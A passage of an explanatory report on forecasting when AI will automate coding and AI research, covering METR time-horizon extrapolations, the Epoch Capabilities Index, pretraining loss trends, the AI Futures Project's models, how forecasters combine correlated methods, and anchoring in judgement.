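The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval and for a lower target of 167 hours, or one month of work.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Months at 4 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min | 2,000 h | 10.1 | 40 | 71 |
| 4 h 49 min | 2,000 h | 8.7 | 35 | 61 |
| 20 h 25 min | 2,000 h | 6.6 | 26 | 46 |
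| 1 h 49 min | 167 h | 6.5 | 26 | 46 |
| 4 h 49 min | 167 h | 5.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 20 h 25 min | 167 h | 3.0 | 12 | 21 |

The doubling time affects the date most, because the time needed to reach the target is proportional to it but depends only on the logarithms of the starting point and the target. Starting from the central estimate and aiming for 2,000 hours, raising the doubling time from four months to seven adds 26 months. Cutting the target to a twelfth brings the date forward by 14 months with a four-month doubling time and by 25 with a seven-month one. Replacing the central estimate with either end of its interval moves the date by 6 to 15 months, even though the upper end is eleven times the lower.

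The starting point has also become more certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file in October 2026 put Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4. The central estimate had hardly changed. At four months per doubling, the new interval gives a wait of 30 to 38 months for a 2,000-hour horizon.

The time horizons of newer models are harder to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert found no logged update after that, so METR's own series does not cover models released in the second half of 2026.

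### Objections to the extrapolation

METR's test suite has few long tasks. Its January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest. METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. When a model solves almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the model's limit. Lee is therefore unsure whether the high score for Opus 4.6 reflects a real acceleration or only noise.

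The METR author replies that the trend matters more than any one model's score. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even fairly large errors in the human times do not change the long-run doubling time much. This is convincing for the average since 2019, but less so for the recent speed-up, which depends heavily on long tasks. The author reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, has raised this problem. The recent rate is also sensitive to how it is measured. When the January update changed the tasks, testing software and set of models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For the 8.7 doublings above, that brings the date forward by about ten months.

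The tasks are also unlike most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself lists: a computer can score every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, few have tight resource limits, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Witkin also thinks the people who provided the times were too few and unrepresentative.

METR agrees with much of this. It found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. It also says its human times are probably longer than an expert in the job would need, because the people it hires lack a regular employee's background and are closer to new hires or freelancers.

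The effect on a date depends on whether the gap between test tasks and real work stays constant. If AI's horizon on real work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, the slope is unchanged and the milestone comes 3.3 doublings later, or 13 months at four months per doubling. If the gap widens, the benchmark slope is also too steep. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark scores would imply, which corresponds to a delay of around 20 months. Some of the difference was expected, since METR thought an expert who knew the work might be up to ten times as fast as the people it timed. Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more for forecasters, but it rests on only a few months of data from one company and on Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

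The horizon also varies widely by type of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's pay and an AI's success rate, although higher-paid jobs should take longer. The METR author can't explain this result.

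In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since unreliability is the main problem with current AI. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, so it expects the same at higher success rates. The similarity supports this less than it seems to, because both numbers come from the same curve with only two adjustable values. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost all of them free of errors, whereas METR has 228 tasks in total.

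Forecasters also have no agreed target. METR's original paper projected when AI would reach a one-month time horizon, and the linear extrapolation gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project guessed AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up its own development, though the figure on METR's scale might be very different. Very long horizons are also hard to define. A three-year project normally involves colleagues and a manager, and METR has no tasks in which the AI works with a person. Its author says there is therefore no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean doing such a project with normal supervision or entirely alone.

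### Straight lines and curves

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The main argument, which the METR author considers a good one, is that AGI could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the 8.7 doublings to 2,000 hours take 24 months, instead of 35 at a constant pace, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the same 8.7 doublings take 52 months. In the AI Futures Project's model, according to the METR author, the setting that controls this effect can move the forecast date for Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

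The data cannot settle the question yet. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a harder test, which fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. Growth in time horizons had clearly sped up since 2023. Two exponential trends described the data best, one for older models and a faster one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

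Others expect slower growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed in early February that AI capabilities are growing exponentially. Later that month, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, which was more than twice that for Opus 4.5. The increase is evidence against a slowdown having already begun, but it doesn't rule out a later one. METR rejects S-shaped growth curves because it sees no slowdown in the data and because tiny changes in early data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

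The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, but argues that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. Developers could increase it very quickly while it was a small part of their budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget.

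*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties horizons to compute more directly. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research computing and the horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate, and the paper models horizon growth as proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halved, a doubling time of four months would become eight, and the wait for a 2,000-hour horizon would go from 35 months to 70. But any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will appear to move together. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the world's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Horizon growth sped up over the same period, when a simple proportional link should have slowed it, although global capacity is only a rough guide to one company's research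 computing.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's suite has few tasks left that are hard enough to test the newest models, so forecasters have turned to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s, each AI model has an ability θ, and a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d))). Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

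Scores have risen faster since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and higher than the faster trend predicted. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this result is only one data point.

An index score does not correspond to a natural milestone, so forecasters convert it into a time horizon. Naam's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the record score rose about 24 points, which implies almost five doublings in 15 months. That is one about every three months, close to METR's own figure of 89 days, but it slightly overstates the underlying rate because Fable 5.2 is above the trend. Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index in the same way and estimated that the best available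 models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This conversion assumes that a relationship found among weaker models still holds for tasks longer than METR can measure. The index and the time horizon are also both biased towards work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows few attempts and no outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

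METR also uses this scale in finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the interval as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Applying that interval to a doubling time of four months puts the 2,000-hour horizon 12 to 27 months away. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, so the whole field may not have sped up as much.

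### Pretraining loss in 2026

Compute forecasts assume that more effective compute keeps producing better models at a predictable rate. Until November 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence of this for the leading companies. Then OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. When it reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve major open problems in mathematics.

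*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Steady exponential growth in compute would instead make the yearly drop smaller over time, because in the formula for L(C) it removes the same percentage of the remaining gap to E each year.

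OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A forecaster who extrapolated this trend at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within a year.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and notes that the code sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This change could hide some earlier progress and so exaggerate the contrast, but it cannot explain a drop that began in 2026. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with the same tokens and got a loss of 0.819, so low loss is not unique to OpenAI's models.

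OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. If that is right, part of the drop may be a one-off return on past investment, and extending the new rate for several years would be a mistake. But OpenAI also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and it thinks a burst of further pretraining advances is conceivable as early as 2027.

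Loss also misses a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. By Naam's rule of thumb, that difference is more than four doublings of the time horizon. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a capability score of only 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

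Not knowing E is a further problem, especially for the Direct Approach, because the same measured loss could mean very different distances from the milestone. OpenAI says it does not know the floor for its sample. If E is 0.6, a model with a loss of 0.76 is 0.16 above it. If E is 0.7, the model is only 0.06 above it and could imitate people for almost three times as long.

Training compute alone is now a poor guide as well. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far less. Growth of 3.6 times a year from GPT-3's 10^23 in 2020 would give about 2 × 10^26 by 2026. Anthropic has built some of the most capable models with less compute than that trend implies, so a forecaster who counted only operations would have underestimated how close they are to any milestone.

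## How do forecasters combine the cues into one estimate?

Surveys, compute trends and benchmarks often point to dates decades apart, so a forecaster who wants a single distribution has to decide how much each should count. Some forecasters weigh the sources in their heads. Others average the outputs of several models using explicit weights, or build one model that takes several cues as inputs. Most then adjust the result by judgement.

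### Weighing a list of sources

The 80,000 Hours review uses judgement alone to combine the forecasts of five groups, putting some weight on each. It gives the date by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI, with reasons to trust or distrust that date. The dates run from 2026 for leaders of AI companies to 2047 for superforecasters. The company leaders know the most about unreleased systems and have been the most accurate about recent progress, but they have reasons to hype their work and have been too optimistic in the past. The superforecasters have a good record on near-term political events, but they know less about AI and answered before ChatGPT came out.

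Readers can see the reasons for this conclusion but not the arithmetic, so they can't work out how far the conclusion would move if, say, the superforecasters' date fell by ten years. The list also mixes dates the groups gave between 2022 and 2025, when opinion was changing quickly.

In a 2023 literature review by Epoch AI, eight staff members each gave five models weights. A model's weight was how likely the staff member thought it was that its assumptions and method were essentially right.

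| Model | What it extrapolates from | Average weight | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Compute needed and affordable | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | How long researchers have tried without success | 0.28 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Past changes in how economies grow | 0.16 | 8% |
| Insights-based model | Share of the necessary discoveries made so far | 0.03 | 8% |
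| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a human brain | 0.03 | 25% |

The combined chance for any year is the weighted average of the last column. For 2050, that is 0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.16 × 8% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25%, or about 29%. Epoch AI, which first fitted a smooth curve to each model, got 27% and a median year of 2089.

The combined estimate depends heavily on who chooses the weights. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83, and their weights put the chance by 2050 at about 41%. Another gave it 0.14, and their weights put the chance at 16%. The method also assumes that exactly one of the five models is right, so the weights add up to 1 and leave no probability that all five are wrong.

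Epoch AI combined judgement-based forecasts separately from model-based ones. It weighted each judgement-based forecast by how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated, giving Samotsvety the most weight (0.40) and AI Impacts' 2022 survey the least (0.08). The combined median of these forecasts was 2045, 44 years earlier than the median for the models. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that people use a lot of information that none of the models include. Keeping the two groups separate also avoids some double counting, since Cotra's personal forecast, for example, comes from the same model as the 2020 report, with updated inputs.

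### Building one model

An average of separate models can't show how the cues affect each other. If spending on computing power slows down, benchmark scores will probably rise more slowly too, and if AI speeds up research, both trends will steepen. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model tries to account for these effects. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and projections of computing power and staff to estimate when a company will have that much. The date moves earlier as AI takes over coding and research gets faster. The project runs the model many times with different parameter values, and the forecast is the spread of the results. Only some of the values come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

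The model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does a similar job with eight. It has two equations:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·ln(C·S/E)))

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

In the first equation, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the software, so C·S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v controls how quickly the share rises from there.

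The second equation gives how fast software improves. L is the number of human researchers, who work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets L/(1 − f) people. If AI does half of the tasks, the human effort on each remaining task doubles. The exponents α and ζ control how much extra labour and computing power help, and β controls how much harder each further improvement gets. Better software raises f, which speeds up the next improvement.

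With METR's inputs, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks by 2032 in the median case. The parameters β and v affect the date most. The model leaves out time horizons because METR thinks they are too poorly defined to support a choice between exponential and faster growth.

METR's note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. This conclusion comes from trying variations on the AI Futures Project's model, so it is weak evidence about models with a different structure. The semi-informative priors model in Epoch AI's table has a median after 2100, but it leaves out almost everything known about current AI systems.

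### Time horizon, revenue and uplift

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates depended heavily on how it expected time horizons to grow, so in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift. Any of the three can be used to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

For revenue, the authors start from the observation that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index now stands at I₀ and revenue at R₀, then revenue at a future score I is:

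R = R₀ × 10^((I − I₀)/15)

They then guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it reached Automated Coder, and read off the index score. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. To allow for this, they assume that revenue is now growing fivefold to sevenfold a year, which is slower than the tenfold annual growth Anthropic has had for several years. At the assumed rates, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

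This is more elaborate than the revenue extrapolation the project described in December 2025. The extrapolation started from about $20 billion a year across the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reached $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A company could replace its own programmers long before then, so the two calculations estimate dates for different milestones.

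Uplift fits into the model more directly, because the model already calculates how much AI speeds up coding at each level of capability. The model takes today's uplift and its current growth rate as inputs. These determine how automation spreads from easy coding tasks to hard ones, and therefore the capability level at which AI could do all of them without people.

Each author runs the model once with each reference quantity and mixes the three resulting distributions:

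F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

Here F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the probabilities of arrival by date t under the three methods, and the forecaster chooses weights that add up to 1. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because its forecasters have a clearer idea of the uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of the coder's time horizon or its maker's revenue. They also expect uplift to grow nearly exponentially as effective compute grows, so the forecast depends less on the choice of curve. However, uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon.

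### The uplift calculation

The authors also give a simple version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1, which is the extra speed that AI adds. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

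log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

Twenty-one months from mid-August 2026 is May 2028.

Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the geometric mean of employees' answers was 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is his judgement based on all of this evidence.

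The doubling time comes mainly from two results at Anthropic, seven months apart. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, so the extra speed rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually capable for its release date. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt think uplift is growing more slowly.

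As the authors point out, the doubling time doesn't change if employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor. A bigger problem is that the two results aren't directly comparable. The earlier one is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Two results are also too few to show whether growth is exponential.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

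| Uplift today | Uplift needed | Months per doubling | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The last row uses 32, the median uplift for an Automated Coder in the full model. The authors prefer 20 because the model does not allow for a company using AI for coding in ways that are less efficient than human work. The difference is only four months, which supports their claim that the target matters less here than for time horizons.

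A reader commenting on the August post questioned whether any amount of uplift shows that a company could do without its programmers. Under METR's simple formula, a 20-fold speed-up means that AI does 95% of the work and people do 5%. If AI can't do that 5%, a company that fires its programmers will finish nothing. The full model assumes that the automation curve would level off at 105% of tasks, a figure METR calls somewhat arbitrary, so AI reaches 100% at some finite level of capability. This assumption is reasonable if the remaining tasks are just harder versions of the ones AI already does, but not if they require something that current systems lack.

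### Three authors, three medians

Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo used the same model, but their median dates for Automated Coder were January 2030, January 2029 and November 2027. Each chose their own parameter values and weights, then adjusted the output by hand.

Kokotajlo changed the forecast very little, making it slightly more confident because the three methods agreed, and one month earlier because of a comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated how fast AI was progressing relative to the scenario, and by August the figure was about 75%. The scenario reached Automated Coder 21 months after publication, which would take 28 months at 75% of the speed (until about August 2027) and 35 months at 60% (until March 2028).

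Lifland moved the date later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because it assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, when a shortage of good data could slow progress.

Halstead thought the model was too confident, and cut its 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Halstead worried that AI's unreliable reasoning and poor alignment with its users' aims might come to limit its usefulness as a coder, even as its technical skill grew. Some evidence supported higher estimates. Early test results suggested that Claude Opus 5 was as good as human experts at choosing promising research directions, and Halstead expected more investment in AI than the model assumed.

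Adjustments like these are often large. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two models to predict a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly harder than Automated Coder. One extrapolated METR's time horizons. The other predicted when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for each gap between the benchmark and real work. The table compares model outputs with final medians for these forecasts and two later ones.

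| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Model median | Final median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | April 2025 | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | 2027 and 2027 | 2028 |
| Three forecasters at FutureSearch | April 2025 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | About December 2027 | November 2027 |

In April 2025, both of Lifland's models gave dates earlier than 2030, so no weighting of the two could have produced 2030. The final adjustment mattered more than the choice between the models.

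Allowing for unknown mistakes turned out to be sensible. The April 2025 code had an error in its estimate of the speed-up from AI between the present and the superhuman coder. In one example, the speed-up halfway there should have been 1.87 but came out as 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported that the error had shifted the model's median by about nine months. But forecasters can't know in advance how large a correction to make, and a correction made for a good reason can still move a forecast in the wrong direction. By November 2026, Lifland expected an even harder milestone in 2027, so the later dates produced by allowing for mistakes looked less accurate than the model's own.

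### Whether agreement makes the forecast more robust

The three reference quantities gave similar dates for Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues call this a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness, and Kokotajlo says the methods reached almost the same answer independently. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are identical, their mixture F is identical to them too, so the agreement doesn't narrow the mixture's spread. Kokotajlo had to add the extra confidence by hand, and how much to add depends on how independent the methods are.

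Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information dependent sources provide. Suppose n estimates have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With k independent estimates it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as informative:

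k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three methods whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent methods. Averaging them cuts the typical error by only 14%, compared with 42% for three independent methods. Adding more methods with the same correlation would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent methods can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.7 here.

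Nobody can measure r for these methods yet, because there are no past arrivals of Automated Coder to test them on. Correlations between experts in other fields give a rough idea. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies, in economic modelling, found correlations from 0.82 to 0.96. At those levels, three sources are worth only 1.0 to 1.1 independent ones. These are all correlations between forecasts, which can be high just because everyone is tracking the same real changes, so the correlations between errors may be lower.

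Broomell and Budescu also modelled where such correlations come from. They treated each expert's forecast as a weighted average of the available cues plus random error. Experts agree more when the cues are correlated, when the experts weight the cues similarly and when their random errors are small. The correlation between the cues was especially important.

The AI Futures Project's three methods should be highly correlated because they all use the same projections of computing power and staff, the same assumptions about how research improves software and the same estimate of how fast AI capabilities are growing. Halstead notes that nobody had updated the projections since December. If effective compute grows more slowly than the project expects, all three methods will give later dates. The methods differ only in how they set the level of capability an Automated Coder needs, and they rely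 on overlapping evidence for that too. Anthropic supplies the main uplift surveys and much of the evidence on revenue growth, and the project relates both measures to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

All three methods were soon wrong at the same time. METR's findings in November implied that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues reported that even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given this less than a 4% chance.

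One person also chose all the parameters for each set of three dates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, though Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift values. Not looking at the results is a weak safeguard when they are as easy to work out as four doublings of five months each. The revenue and time horizon of an Automated Coder are also so uncertain that a forecaster could use either one to justify a wide range of dates.

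Forecasters can agree on a date while disagreeing about the capability required. In the 2025 forecasts, Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder from the time-horizon model. But Lifland's central estimate of the horizon needed was ten years, eighty times Jurkovic's estimate of a month and a half.

Adding forecasters may improve an estimate more than adding methods. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) averaged people's estimates of statistical correlations and found that both improved accuracy, but extra experts generally helped much more than extra methods used by the same expert. Estimating correlations is a different task from forecasting AI, but the August results fit the pattern. Kokotajlo's three methods nearly agreed, while the three authors' medians were spread over more than two years. Someone who saw only Kokotajlo's three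 dates would have underestimated the uncertainty. The three authors are colleagues who influence each other's estimates, so their spread is probably too narrow as well.

### Equal weights

If nobody can measure how reliable each cue is, it may be better to weight them equally. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes examined predictions of numerical outcomes, such as students' grades, from several numerical measures. Simple formulas with less than optimal weights did better than experts who combined the measures intuitively. Equal weights also worked well.

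Economists have found something similar. According to Timmermann, in *Forecast Combinations*, simple combinations that ignore the correlations between forecast errors often beat methods that try to calculate the best weights. *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) suggests that this happens because analysts have to estimate the best weights from limited data, and mistakes in those weights add error that can cancel out the benefit. But Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual way of producing and testing combinations causes the puzzle, so equal weights may be easier to beat than they seem.

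The AI being forecast has not arrived yet, so forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate weights. That is a strong reason to at least check what equal weights would give. The weights hardly matter for the five judgement-based forecasts in Epoch AI's review, where a simple average puts the chance by 2050 at 53%, compared with 57% using the staff's weights. For the five models, equal weights reduce the chance by 2050 from 29% to 20%, so the staff's opinions of the models account for much of the result.

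Even equal weights depend on someone's choice of what to include. Three of Epoch AI's five models rely on broad historical patterns rather than on the details of AI development, so together they get 60% of an equally weighted average. Splitting Cotra's model into separate lifetime, genome and evolution models would shift the average towards compute without adding any evidence. Dawes's results also concern cues that people had already tested against many known outcomes. The choice of weights matters little for the August forecast, because its three distributions have similar dates.

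### Comparing people's inputs with their answers

Forecasters who don't build a model may still have opinions about its inputs. Entering those opinions into someone else's model produces an implied date, which can be compared with the date the forecasters give directly. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, did this for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 debating and forecasting catastrophic risks. About two thirds of the experts who answered the relevant questions specialised in AI or in existential risk generally.

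Forecasters in the tournament had predicted how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run and how quickly image-recognition algorithms would become more efficient. Hadshar put these forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from language models' pretraining loss, and left most of the other inputs at their default values.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
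|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Both groups expected much slower growth than Epoch AI did, but with either group's forecasts, the model still put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 above 50%. When asked for that chance directly in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.75%, about a fourteenth of the model's figure based on their forecasts. The experts' median was about a quarter of the model's figure based on theirs.

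These answers could be incoherent. People who think about spending and algorithms one question at a time may never notice what their answers imply together, and may answer the overall question from a general sense that such things rarely happen. The data contain another small sign of this. The survey question defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of growth that fast by 2100 was 2.75%, lower than the 3.75% they later gave for transformative AI by 2070. An extra 30 years should not lower the probability, though they may have changed their minds between the two questions.

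The forecasters may instead have distrusted the model. It came out in May 2023, after the tournament ended, and they never endorsed its assumption that a certain amount of effective compute is enough for transformative AI. They could also have expected very capable AI without expecting it to make the world economy grow by 15% in a year.

We can calculate how much distrust this would take by treating each group's medians as one person's views. If that person thinks the model has probability w of being right, their overall probability of transformative AI by 2070 must be at least w × 53% for the superforecasters and w × 65% for the experts, even if they consider it impossible whenever the model is wrong. The superforecasters answered 3.75%, so their w can be at most 3.75/53, or about 7%. The experts answered 16%, so their w can be at most 16/65, or about 25%. Epoch AI's staff gave Cotra's model,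 which is built in much the same way, an average weight of 50%.

Distrust is therefore a coherent explanation only for someone who thinks the model is very probably wrong. For the experts, that is an ordinary degree of scepticism. The superforecasters would have needed to be at least 93% sure that a model of this kind fails, and the survey figures don't show whether they considered that question.

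## Do forecasters anchor on a single cue?

Someone who bases a forecast almost entirely on one cue may have found the best evidence available or may be anchoring on a number. An outsider usually can't tell which from the forecast alone. To isolate anchoring, psychologists give people a number that is obviously uninformative and measure how far it shifts their estimates.

### Anchoring in the laboratory

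The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

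The numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the estimates were 20 points apart, a ratio of 20/55, or about 36%. Psychologists call this ratio the anchoring index. It is 0 if people ignore the number and 1 if they repeat it. The right value here was 0 because the wheel carried no information.

Tversky and Kahneman also gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently worked out the first few steps and then adjusted upwards, but not nearly far enough. This task is closer to what AI forecasters do, because the starting number was relevant and came from the students' own calculation.

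In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied why such adjustments fall short. They used questions for which people supply their own starting point. For example, many Americans estimate when George Washington became president by starting from 1776 and moving later. They found that people tend to stop at the first value that seems plausible, which is at the edge of the plausible range closest to their starting point. A forecaster who starts from a survey date of 2042, and who would on reflection find anything from 2028 to 2038 plausible, would stop at 2038 rather than at the midpoint, 2033.

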